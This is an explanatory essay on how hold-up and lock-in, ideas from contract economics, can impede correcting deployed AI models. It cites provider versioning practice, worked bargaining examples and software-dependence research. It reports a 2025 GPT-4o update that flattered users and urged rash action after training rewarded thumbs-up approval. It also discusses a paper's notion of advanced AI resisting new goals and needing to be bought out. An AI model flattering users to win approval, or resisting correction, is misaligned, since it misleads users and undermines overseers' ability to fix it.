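# Hold-up and lock-in after deployment as barriers to correcting AI systems

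## What it means to correct an AI system that people already use

Hold-up and lock-in are terms from the economics of contracts for what can happen after people have put money, work or time into a relationship that they cannot leave without significant loss. In artificial intelligence, the relationship is with a model in daily use. A company releases the model, other companies build products on it, and people get used to it before the developer finds a fault. Removing the fault then disadvantages others who rely on the model, and some of them may be strong enough to delay the change, weaken it or demand something in return.

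A mild real-world case began on Friday, 25 April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished rolling out an update to its model GPT-4o. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users in small trials before the launch had seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the unease of some of its expert testers. To correct the problem, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

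As corrections go, this was easy. The faulty version had been live for a few days, so hardly anyone had built on it, and OpenAI had an earlier version to go back to. (GPT-4o's eventual withdrawal was a harder business.)

Suppose instead that the flattering version has been in service for a year, and the retraining that removes the flattery also makes answers shorter and changes how the model lays out tables. An insurer's claims software reads those tables and fails when a column moves. A tutoring company has tested two hundred lessons against the old, warm tone. A man who talks to the model every evening finds the new one cold. None of them asked for flattery, but they all lose something when the provider removes it. With so many users, some loss of this kind is close to certain. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the April episode, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people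 a week and conceded that no single default could suit them all.

### Who can change what

The provider develops a model and serves it to others. An operator is a business or developer that builds a product or workflow on that model, usually through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A user interacts with the system directly, in the provider's own app or in an operator's product. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, defines "operator" and "user" in nearly the same way.

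Normally, only the provider can change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI says it updates a model by fine-tuning a base model on examples of ideal answers, then having it write answers that several reward signals score, and training it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in that update had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. A repair made by the same method carries the same risk of side effects, so the moved column in the insurer's table is a plausible example.

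The provider also runs the software around the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the request router that directs each query, the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous content, and the sampling logic that governs how the model picks its words. The provider also decides who gets access. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* for October 2026 includes GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research that only approved organisations may use.

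Operators have fewer means of correction than providers. They choose the model and version, write the system prompt for their own product, add filters and decide who can use it. Their control over the system prompt limits what the provider can fix directly. OpenAI could patch ChatGPT on a Sunday night because it writes ChatGPT's system prompt. The insurer writes the prompt for its own product, so the provider must either ask the insurer to change it or take a more drastic measure. The provider can also set rules that no operator may switch off. OpenAI separates a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. If a provider corrects flattery by changing a default, operators can therefore still instruct the model to flatter users.

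Users can write custom instructions, pick another model where the app offers one, or leave. Anthropic suggests that people who miss a retired model ask the newer model to read old conversations they valued and draft instructions for itself based on them, though the company admits that this has limits.

Some operators get a model through a cloud company instead of directly from its provider. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that Amazon Bedrock and one of Google Cloud's services, which sell access to Claude models, set their own retirement dates for them, so a provider's withdrawal of a model may take effect on different days on different platforms.

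### From a new instruction to a recall

From here on, "correction" means any change made after release to remove faulty or harmful behaviour. The list below orders corrections by how much they disrupt what people rely on, from least to most.

1. New instructions. The provider or the operator rewrites the system prompt. This takes hours and leaves the weights alone, but it may only dampen the fault; OpenAI followed its own prompt edit with a rollback the next day.
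2. Filters. Separate software screens what goes into the model or comes out of it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 it added monitoring that can stop a conversation for review while the model is carrying out a task.
3. Rerouting. The provider sends certain requests, say those from people in distress, to a different model.
4. Rollback. The provider restores an earlier version, with whatever faults that one had.
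5. Retraining. The provider trains the behaviour out and releases a new version, in which other things may have shifted too.
6. Restriction. The model stays up, but for fewer people or with fewer functions.
7. Retirement. The provider withdraws the model, and requests to it fail.
8. Recall. The provider or operator takes back or disables something already in customers' hands. The word comes from product safety, and it fits awkwardly where the customer never held a copy.

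The ranking is rough, because how much notice people get matters about as much as the kind of change. An operator with a year's warning may adapt easily to a system's retirement, but the same operator may lose a day's business because of an unannounced prompt edit.

### Versions and fixed versions

Operators protect themselves against surprises by choosing a version and staying on it. The terms for this are fairly simple, but the way providers name things makes them confusing.

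A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, traditionally with a date in its name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without any action by the operator. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's changelog records that the company repointed it four times between late June and late November 2026. OpenAI offers the alias for trying out improvements and recommends its numbered models for products in use. Some snapshots also have undated names. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias.

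Pinning means choosing a snapshot so that behaviour stays the same until the provider shuts that snapshot down. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots, and recommends that they pin a version and run their own tests. This is sensible advice for the operator, but it makes correction harder. Anthropic commits not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and releases any updated version under a new one. Under such a commitment, the insurer that pinned the flattering model keeps using it, and retraining doesn't help its customers until the insurer switches or the old snapshot is shut down. Until then, the provider can change only the router, the classifiers and the sampling around the model.

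Even a pinned model can drift slightly, because changes to that machinery occasionally alter what the customer sees, as Anthropic acknowledges. A provider can also fix a model without changing its name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI repaired a bug that had made two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at handling images. It kept both names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Few would object to that repair, but it still left the retesting to customers.

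Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement (OpenAI prefers "shutdown") is the withdrawal itself. The model works as before between the two dates. For example, Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and set its retirement for 30 November, which meets its minimum notice of 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster retirement, in which case customers get as much notice as is reasonably possible. The policy does not specify how much notice is reasonable or who decides.

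### A supplier, a buyer and a set of dies

The economic terms are easiest to learn from an example outside computing. Suppose a small metalworking firm agrees to stamp doors for one car maker and cuts a set of steel dies to the shape of that door. The dies are worth $1 million to the firm while the orders last, but only $100,000 to anyone else, as scrap.

The dies are a relationship-specific investment, meaning money, work or time that is worth much less outside one relationship. The $900,000 the firm would lose if the car maker walked away is the quasi-rent, the part of the investment's value that depends on the relationship continuing. The firm can refuse a bad price without losing anything until it cuts the dies, but after that the car maker knows the firm has $900,000 to lose.

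A contract only partly protects the firm because it is incomplete, meaning that it does not provide for every circumstance that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. The order does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and a court could not check some of the facts. They leave other gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then.

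Suppose the gap here concerns the latch. Two years in, the car maker learns that the door can fly open on a bad road and needs a new shape. Recutting the dies will cost the firm $200,000. If the firm asks the car maker for that amount, it is recovering a real cost of the change. If it asks for $700,000 because no other supplier could be ready before spring, the extra $500,000 is hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk investment, or one's own power to block a change, to extract better terms after the deal is made. The car maker could also hold up the firm by threatening to take its orders elsewhere unless the firm recuts the dies for free.

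Lock-in is the state in which switching or changing is so burdensome that the parties stay with what they have. It can occur without any threats. The firm and the car maker might get on well and still put off the new door for a year because the change is a nuisance to both, leaving the driver with a bad latch in the meantime.

People who use an AI system also make investments that are specific to one model. An insurer's prompts, its tests and the code that reads the model's tables may all be worth less with another model. A fine-tuned model, which an operator has trained further on its own data, is a clearer example, because OpenAI shuts down such versions on the same schedule as the base model. A man who has talked to the model every evening for a year has invested that time in it.

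The comparison also suggests that providers will keep needing to make corrections. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the scoring rule used to train a model, is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract: designers cannot think of everything they want, and cannot always express what they do think of. They call the resulting errors routine and largely unavoidable. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal fits this description well. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that because training is still imperfect, a given model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, so people must be able to find and correct these. A provider therefore signs up customers knowing that it will probably have to change the product, but not knowing how. The contract can reserve a general right to make changes but can hardly list them in advance.

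### What the evidence has to settle

When somebody resists a correction, three facts decide how to judge the resistance.

Only the part of a user's investment that would not carry over to another model or version counts as sunk. An insurer that has spent millions on claims software may still be able to swap the model in two weeks, while a two-person firm with a fine-tuned model may have its whole business at stake. The volume of complaints is poor evidence of how much a user has sunk, and records of what a migration actually required are better.

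An operator that asks for three months to rewrite its code is reporting a practical difficulty. If the same operator supplies a large share of the provider's revenue and says it will move to a rival unless the old version stays available, it is making a threat, and any softening of the correction that follows is a concession. The two can look alike to outsiders, because a party making a threat does better to present it as a practical difficulty. It helps to ask whether the party could carry out the threat, and whether it would lose more than the provider by doing so. Providers can also threaten operators, since they control access and prices.

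Leaving a flawed model uncorrected harms some of its users, including those who enjoy its flattery and would vote to keep it. It also harms people who neither provide, deploy nor use the model, such as the business partner of someone whom the model has encouraged to do something rash. Askell and colleagues separate the people on whose behalf a model acts from third parties, whose interests it should merely take into account, and bargaining over a correction tends to divide people in the same way. An agreement to keep the old version running for another six months can suit both the provider and the operator while harming people whom neither of them consulted.

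## How hold-up theory applies to correcting a deployed model

Economists developed hold-up theory in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why a firm sometimes buys its supplier instead of signing a contract with it. The theory depends on what each side can do to the other after one of them has sunk money into the deal. It fits providers and operators fairly well, but needs more adjustment for people harmed by a faulty model who have no deal with anyone.

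### The printing press

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000. The press would bring in only $1,000 a day if he moved it elsewhere. The quasi-rent is the $5,500 minus the $1,500 running costs and that $1,000, which leaves $3,000.

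The publisher cannot take all of it, because a second publisher would pay $3,500 to use the press where it stands. The first publisher can push the price down to just above $3,500 before the owner switches to the second, so the owner can lose up to $2,000 to hold-up. An owner who accepts the lower price no longer recovers what he paid for the press, but he still does better than he would by moving it.

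The amount a party can lose to hold-up depends on its next-best alternative as well as on how much it has spent, so an insurer that can switch models in two weeks has little to lose.

Either side of the printing-press deal can attempt a hold-up. The publisher might claim that business is bad and demand a lower price. The press owner, who knows that a newspaper has to come out tomorrow, might invent breakdowns or heavy maintenance bills and ask for more. Klein and colleagues point out that such claims are hard to disprove in court, and that the delay of going to court can itself be a threat. They suggest this may be why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, because a book can wait and any press in the country can print it. An operator with a live service is in a similar position to the newspaper, since it can't easily wait or switch suppliers.

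The publisher and the owner did not depend on each other at first. Williamson (2009) describes in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, how a contest among many bidders becomes an exchange between very few once one of them has won and invested, a change he had earlier named the fundamental transformation. Some of the dependence can grow during the contract, as people learn by doing. A tutoring company that could have picked any of several similar models in January may know one model's behavior so well by December that switching would be difficult, even though it never decided to commit to that model.

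Timing alone can have the same effect. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) gives the example of a wedding caterer. Six months before the wedding, the family can choose among many caterers and the caterer among many weddings, but a week before, neither can easily replace the other. *Market-induced Asset Specificity* (Lewin-Solomons, 2004) observes that suppliers often feel exposed to hold-up even when their equipment would suit any customer, and attributes this to market conditions. By the same reasoning, an operator whose code works with models from five providers is still exposed if the other four have no spare capacity when it needs to switch.

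Hold-up can happen even if, as Williamson thinks, most people keep their word most of the time without calculating whether it benefits them. He is concerned with the rare disturbance that a contract does not cover and that puts a lot of money at stake, because the temptation to depart from the spirit of the deal is strongest then. A serious fault in a model that thousands of businesses already use would be such a disturbance.

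### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants more, but the contract has no term for a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to have one and can charge for agreeing.

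The provider of an AI model is normally in the same position as the press owner. It holds the weights, so it decides on tone, table layout and anything else the contract does not mention. It can also give up some of that control. Anthropic, for example, promises not to change the weights behind a named snapshot, which gives the customer a specific right.

Grossman and Hart assume that once the facts are known, both sides know them equally well and can renegotiate at no cost. The second print run then goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs, whoever owns the press. Ownership only determines who collects the gain. The harm occurs earlier, when people invest less because they expect to lose part of the return. Under these assumptions, hold-up would never stop a worthwhile correction to an AI model, but it would make somebody pay for the correction and make customers wary of building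 on the model in the first place. A worthwhile correction fails only if bargaining is costly or ill-informed, or if somebody with an interest in the outcome is missing from it.

Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, argued that parties can partly make up for the gaps in a contract by what they build into it at the start. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the lesson to be that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the second. For example, an operator guaranteed a year on its current snapshot can ask for something in return for moving early, but it would have no such leverage if its contract let the provider change anything at any time.

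### What Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield carried over

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018) applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. It treats the designer as the principal, who wants something done, and the AI system as the agent that does it. The reward function takes the place of the contract and, like a contract, has gaps.

They draw on work on control rights, which shows that joint profit is highest when control goes to the party whose uncontracted decisions affect that profit most. If that party is the agent, the best answer may be to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences. Similarly, a system that tags photographs on a social network would have its reward based on wider results as well as on correct tags. Those results would include the bad publicity and loss of staff that an offensive tag can cause.

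A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less teaching of what the tests don't measure, so it may do better to pay a flat salary. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks in April 2025 looks like the same mistake, because approval is easier to count than good advice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argue that contracts rely on the law and custom around them to supply missing terms. A worker paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in her way, even if nobody mentioned it, because she knows she would face consequences for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will need to draw on such norms from outside the reward function. If they are right, a system that lacks these norms will need more corrections than an employee would, because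 the provider has to change the model to fill gaps that an employee would fill with good sense. Each change reopens the arrangement with the people who rely on the model.

They describe a trade-off in renegotiation. A designer can set behaviour early, knowing little, or adjust it later, knowing more, when the change may mean paying somebody to give up the old arrangement. They were thinking of advanced AI systems that might resist new goals and would have to be "bought out". Customers who have built on a model can also ask for payment, even if the model is not advanced. Later work has mostly kept to the relationship between the AI system and its designer or user. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as the agent and its developer or user as the principal, and notes that the implications of incomplete contracting for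 language models remain underexplored. Applying the theory to the provider's bargain with its own customers therefore extends these papers, though it returns to the kind of parties the economists first had in mind.

### When operators fear the provider

The numbers in these worked examples are illustrative. Suppose an operator that spends *i* on integrating a model into its product gets a return of 20√*i*, so each extra dollar adds less than the last. If the operator keeps the whole return, it maximizes 20√*i* − *i* by spending 100, which returns 200 and leaves a net surplus of 100.

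Now suppose the operator expects the provider to take half the return once the work is done, through higher prices or a forced move to a more expensive version. The operator will choose *i* to maximise 10√*i* − *i*, so it spends only 25. The return falls to 100 and the two companies' combined net surplus falls to 75, of which the operator keeps 25 and the provider 50. An operator that did not expect this would spend 100, give up half of the 200 return and only break even.

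Nobody gets the missing 25. If the provider could bind itself to charge a flat fee of 60 at the start and take none of the return, it would earn 60 and the operator 40, and both would do better than under the threat of hold-up. The provider therefore also gains from being able to make a binding commitment, which contractual remedies try to make possible.

Hold-up is a much smaller problem when the operator has a decent alternative. If half the value of the integration would survive a switch to a rival's model, the provider can bargain only over the other half. An even split of that half leaves the operator with three quarters of the return, so it invests about 56 and the surplus comes to about 94. A second publisher has the same effect in the press example. Operators can also create the alternative themselves by writing software that doesn't rely on any one model's peculiarities, though Williamson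 notes that designing for less dependence usually reduces performance somewhat. Klein and colleagues count such precautions, along with standby facilities, among the real costs of hold-up, and operators bear these costs even if the provider never exploits their dependence.

Corrections make this fear harder to dispel. When a provider says that an old version is unsafe and customers must move to a more expensive one, an operator may be unable to tell whether the provider's motive is safety or the higher price. The press owner's alleged breakdown raises the same problem. A provider could abuse any right broad enough to let it fix faults it has not yet discovered.

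### When dependents can charge for a correction

Operators could protect themselves by getting a veto over changes. Suppose they have one, and a fix would be worth 20 to the provider but cost the operators 10 in rewritten prompts and new tests. The fix is worth making, since its benefit exceeds its cost by 10.

The operators will refuse anything below 10, and the provider will pay up to 20. If they split the gain of 10 evenly, the operators receive 15. Ten of that covers their expenses, which is no more objectionable than paying for any other work. The other 5 is a concession they extract because they could have refused. The provider keeps 5, and the fix goes ahead.

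A veto can prevent fixes that cost operators more than they benefit the provider. If the fix were worth only 8 to the provider, a provider free to act alone would still make it, leaving everyone together 2 worse off. Operators with a veto would stop it, or at least make the provider take their costs into account. Grossman and Hart found the same problem of allocating control in the ownership of factories. When the provider controls changes, corrections are quick but operators hesitate to invest. Giving operators control makes them more confident about investing but also lets them charge for corrections. Which arrangement yields the larger joint profit depends on whose investments matter more, but joint profit doesn't include the harm a faulty model can do to third parties.

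### People outside the bargain

Suppose fixing a larger fault is worth 60 in total. The provider gets 20 of that through lower support costs and a better reputation. The other 40 goes to outsiders, such as the business partners and relatives of people who get reckless advice from the model. Operators and users would spend 30 on migrating to the corrected version. Some would leave instead, costing the provider 30 in profit.

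Counting everyone's gains and losses, the fix is worth 60 and costs 30, so it should happen. This sum leaves out the departures because it assumes that rivals gain what the provider loses. The provider itself would gain 20 and lose 30, so it leaves the fault in place. It is locked in even though it has neither made nor received a threat, and outsiders bear the harm.

The table varies the cost of migration and the damages the provider expects to pay if it does not correct the fault. Departures cost the provider 30 in every case.

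| Migration cost | Liability for leaving the fault | Net gain to everyone from the fix | Net gain to the provider | Does the provider act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30 | −10 | No |
| 30 | 15 | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| 70 | 0 | −10 | −10 | No |
| 70 | 15 | −10 | 5 | Yes |

When migration costs 30, a liability of 15 is enough to make the provider fix the model, even though it is far below the 40 that outsiders lose. Any liability above 10 would be enough, because without liability the fix would leave the provider 10 worse off.

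When migration costs 70, leaving the system alone is the efficient choice, and the provider makes it without any pressure. Williamson generalizes this idea of efficient inertia in his criterion of remediableness. He presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless somebody can describe a feasible alternative that is still better after the costs of switching to it. He accepts that sunk costs may justify delaying an improvement, and that critics can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles are unfair, for example because they involve predatory conduct.

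The last row is a warning for lawmakers, because the same liability that produced a good correction now forces one that costs more than it is worth. In practice, more expensive migration would probably drive away more customers and raise the provider's loss above 30. That might deter the provider from making the correction, but nothing guarantees that the two errors cancel out.

Distinguishing efficient inertia from harm to outsiders depends mostly on whose gains and losses are counted. Without the 40 for outsiders in the first row, the fix appears to be worth 20, less than the migration cost of 30. The provider and its customers could then both honestly say that the change isn't worth the trouble.

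### Why bargaining may not put it right

In principle the outsiders could pay the provider to make the fix, since they gain 40 from it and the provider needs only a little over 10 to make it worthwhile. Williamson recounts a related argument by Ronald Coase, the economist who brought transaction costs into the theory of the firm. If bargaining cost nothing, the people harmed by an activity and the people who carry it on would always reach an efficient deal, however the law had assigned their rights. Coase meant this as a reason to "study the world of positive transaction costs", though some economists took it as a description of how contracts work in practice.

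For a deployed model, those costs are high. The harm may be spread over many people who each lose a little, and negotiating would cost any one of them more than the fault does. Each would also prefer that the others paid. Some do not know that a model contributed to their harm, and future victims do not yet know that they will be harmed. That leaves only the provider and the operators to bargain, and even a perfect bargain between them would not protect the outsiders. Correcting the model would gain the provider and operators 20 in total and cost them 30, so they would agree to keep the faulty version.

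A fix can also fail because too many operators have to agree to it. Suppose that the fix worth 20 in the earlier example would cost each of ten operators 1, and that any of them can veto it. Each knows that the other nine's consent is useless without its own, so each can hold out for more than its costs. If each demands 3, the provider would have to pay 30 and drops the fix, even though with smaller payments it would have left everyone better off.

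Private information can prevent a worthwhile deal even between two parties. Suppose the operators act as one and can make one final demand. They know the fix will cost them 10 but not whether it is worth 12 or 20 to the provider, and they consider the two values equally likely. Asking for just under 12 always succeeds and earns them about 2. Asking for just under 20 succeeds half the time and earns them about 5 on average. They therefore ask for just under 20, and half the time the provider refuses and a fix worth more than it costs is not made. Grossman and Hart ruled this out by assuming that both sides know the same facts. But a provider usually knows more than its customers about how bad a fault is, and it has reason to play down how much it needs the change. The customers know more about what moving would cost them, and they have reason to exaggerate those costs.

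### Grievance without a veto

In the models described so far, the parties act on calculated self-interest. Hart and Moore's 2008 paper adds resentment. It distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court can't. A judge can establish whether a caterer served food at a wedding, but not whether the cake was as good as it should have been. Hart and Moore assume that people willingly perform within the spirit of a contract when they get what they feel entitled to, and hold back some of that performance when they don't. They call this "shading".

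The contract is called a reference point because people base their sense of entitlement on it. If it allows only one outcome, nobody feels cheated by it. If it allows several, each side feels entitled to the one it likes best, and at least one side will usually be disappointed. A person's aggrievement, *a*, is the gap between the best outcome the contract allowed him and the one he got, and he shades until he has reduced the other side's payoff by θ*a*, where θ is a number between 0 and 1.

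Suppose a contract lets a provider either keep a model's old tone, which is worth 100 to an operator, or replace it with one worth 80. The provider replaces it. The operator's aggrievement is 20, and if θ is one half, it will impose a loss of 10 on the provider, perhaps by paying late, refusing small favours or no longer reporting bugs. The correction is still worthwhile if the provider gains 20 from it, but not if it gains only 8. In the second case, a provider that foresees the reaction will not attempt the correction, even though the operator has no veto and has asked for nothing.

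Hart and Moore called their behavioural assumptions strong and said that no single experiment supported precisely what they had assumed. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) then tested the idea in an experimental paper with the same main title, *Contracts as Reference Points*. Each session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, who traded for 15 periods. In each period the experimenters randomly formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers, which left little room for reputations. Each buyer wanted one unit and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete.

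The buyer first chose between a rigid contract, which fixed one price, and a flexible contract, which set a range from which the buyer would later pick the price. The two sellers then competed in an auction, starting at 35, that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The top of the range was always 140. Everyone learned the seller's costs only after the auction. Costs were 20 with a probability of 80 per cent, and 80 otherwise. Fixed prices could not exceed 75, so a buyer with a rigid contract could not trade when costs were high. Anyone who failed to trade received 10.

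Finally, the seller chose the quality. Normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer and low quality 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more to supply, so a seller who chose it paid 5 to make the buyer lose 40. Selfish sellers would never do this, so buyers who expected selfish sellers would always choose the flexible contract, which allowed trade whatever the costs turned out to be.

The participants behaved differently. Under flexible contracts, many sellers shaded, depending on the price they received, even though buyers paid them significantly more on average than under rigid contracts. Sellers hardly ever shaded under rigid contracts. Rigid contracts were more profitable for buyers despite the lost trades, and a substantial share of buyers chose them. When the experimenters narrowed the range of prices in the flexible contract, shading declined. When they removed the competition between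 sellers, significant shading appeared under rigid contracts too.

These results are hard to explain by a simple dislike of unequal shares, because sellers earned the least under the contracts they resented least. Fehr and colleagues conclude that competition makes a contract's terms seem legitimate, so people dispute what happens within those terms but not the terms themselves.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI services. In the laboratory, the sellers did the shading, but the party aggrieved by a model correction is usually a customer. Consumers accept a provider's standard terms without negotiating but can choose among providers, so it is unclear whether they resemble the participants who had competition or those who did not. They may not think about the terms at all. Hart and Moore cite evidence that customers judge the fairness of a transaction by the prices they paid before,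 and a user may well judge a new version by how the model behaved last month. If so, a clause that reserves the right to change the service may protect the provider in court but do little to prevent resentment. A firm retirement date announced at sign-up is more likely to feel like part of the deal.

There is a good case that an angry reaction from users is not hold-up. No user can stop the provider from changing the model, and most people who cancel a subscription because they dislike the new version are not bargaining, since they would cancel even if nobody were listening. For firms that do not merge, Klein and colleagues count the withdrawal of future business as a protection against hold-up, alongside explicit contracts that a court will enforce. On that view, customers who leave a provider that has exploited them help to deter such exploitation.

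The objection holds for scattered users. Their departures correspond to the cost of 30 in the outsiders example, which can keep a provider locked in to a faulty version even though no one has extracted anything. Shading doesn't change this, because in Hart and Moore's account people shade out of resentment, without asking for better terms. The objection is weaker when a large operator, or a group of users acting together, threatens to leave unless the old version returns but would in fact stay if the provider held firm. They have no formal veto, but they are using what the provider has sunk into serving them to get better terms, which is hold-up in the ordinary sense.

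A provider loses business whether it abuses its position or removes a dangerous fault that its customers happened to enjoy, so customer departures alone don't show which it has done. The non-customers whom the fault was harming cannot offset that loss, because they have no business to withdraw.

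## How software comes to depend on a model's behaviour

Some of an operator's investment in a model is easy to see, such as the weeks its engineers spend on integration. The rest is reliance on things the model happens to do, which no contract mentions and the operator may not have noticed. Software engineers encountered this kind of reliance long before language models.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who had worked on the company's core C++ libraries, found that even simple changes to a library broke programs far away from it. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation promises. Titus Winters named this Hyrum's law.

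An interface is the agreed way for one program to call another, and the implementation is the code behind it. In theory the owner can rewrite the implementation at will as long as the interface stays the same, but users come to rely on the implementation's speed, the order of its results and even its mistakes. Engineers call preserving those mistakes for the users' sake bug-for-bug compatibility.

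The spreadsheet program Excel, for example, treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the error to Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet. Microsoft copied the Lotus date system so that people could move their worksheets to Excel. If Microsoft corrected the error now, almost every date in existing worksheets would shift by a day, some formulas would go wrong, and Excel's dates would not match those in other programs. The error makes Excel give the wrong day of the week for dates before 1 March 1900, which few people use. Microsoft has kept the error, which seems right on these facts.

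This is lock-in without hold-up, since Microsoft's account mentions no customer demands. The harm is also tiny, whereas the harm from a model that encourages people to act rashly would not be. Users can still apply pressure without meaning to bargain. *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, a short essay on software design, observes that their complaints can force a supplier to preserve behaviour it never wanted to support.

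Warnings in the documentation do little to prevent this. C++ has a standard sorting function that makes no promise about the order of items that tie. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM*, a post about a widely used set of programming tools, quotes a design document according to which Google found a couple of thousand tests that relied on sorting behaviour of this kind anyway. (Some projects now shuffle such results on purpose.)

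### How an operator comes to rely on a model's quirks

A retailer might build an assistant to answer complaints about bills. Its developer starts with a plain prompt and finds that the model apologises too much, so she adds a sentence about apologies. The replies then become curt, so she adds another sentence to soften them. After a few weeks the prompt works well, but much of it compensates for the tendencies of one version of the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how this dependence makes it harder to choose a replacement, because a good model can look bad when it runs on a prompt written for another.

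Next she writes a parser, a piece of code that picks the refund amount out of each reply. It reads the amount from the last line because the model nearly always puts it there, although the provider never promised that it would.

The team then tests the model on 500 old complaints, finds that 94% of the replies are acceptable, and decides that any future version must reach 92%. That threshold is based on what the old model could do, which may differ from what customers need. If the team also saves the old replies as its examples of good answers, a new version can score lower for wording a correct answer differently.

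Some operators fine-tune the model, which ties their work more closely to one version. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code changes in which developers moved away from withdrawn models. Kim classed about 2% of the applications as fine-tuned, 8% as using retrieval from documents, 13% as using tools or agents, and 78% as relying on prompts alone. The fine-tuned applications needed by far the most new code.

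The retailer now gives its assistant tools to look up an account and issue a refund. In testing, the model always looks up the account first, so the team never writes a check that enforces this order. Such behaviour can change between model versions. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Claude models keep the tests embedded in a piece of code. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 dropped all the Rust tests, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. Claude Haiku 3 kept every Python test of one kind, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. Software that relied on either behaviour would have behaved differently after an upgrade, even if the new model wrote better code.

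Finally, the team sees that the model refuses to discuss other customers' accounts, so it decides not to build a filter for that. This shortcut is tempting, but it is unclear how many operators take it. Those who do can't assume that correcting another behaviour will leave refusals unchanged or strengthen them. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) compared models whose training had made them more or less sycophantic, meaning prone to agreeing too much with users, on 296 clearly harmful requests. Sycophancy changed substantially in both directions, but refusals did not consistently change with it.

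By this stage the retailer depends on many model behaviours it has never written down, and an upgrade may not prompt it to document them. In Kim's sample, only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checked or evaluated anything.

### Why a narrow fix changes other things

Users of a conventional program that returns a date can depend on little besides the date, its format and how long it takes to arrive. A language model returns prose, so its users can depend on the length, tone, layout, wording and order of points, and on whether the model asks a question first. The provider promises almost none of this. Operators can also send the model any text they like, so they find and use behaviours that the provider has never tested.

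A single behaviour is also harder to change in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer can usually repair the code that handles dates without touching the code that sorts names, but a model's behaviours all come from the same set of weights. When a provider corrects one behaviour, it can disturb others that use some of the same weights.

Sycophancy is a well-studied example. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a model that gives in to a mistaken user is overdoing the useful behaviour of revising its answer in light of what it has just read. They gave models factual questions, each with a suggested answer attributed either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook or a lookup tool. In half the cases, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

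Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. So some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to flattery is reluctance to change its answer at all. When Shapira and colleagues told the models not to defer to users, they also became less responsive to trustworthy sources, and the two effects were closely correlated.

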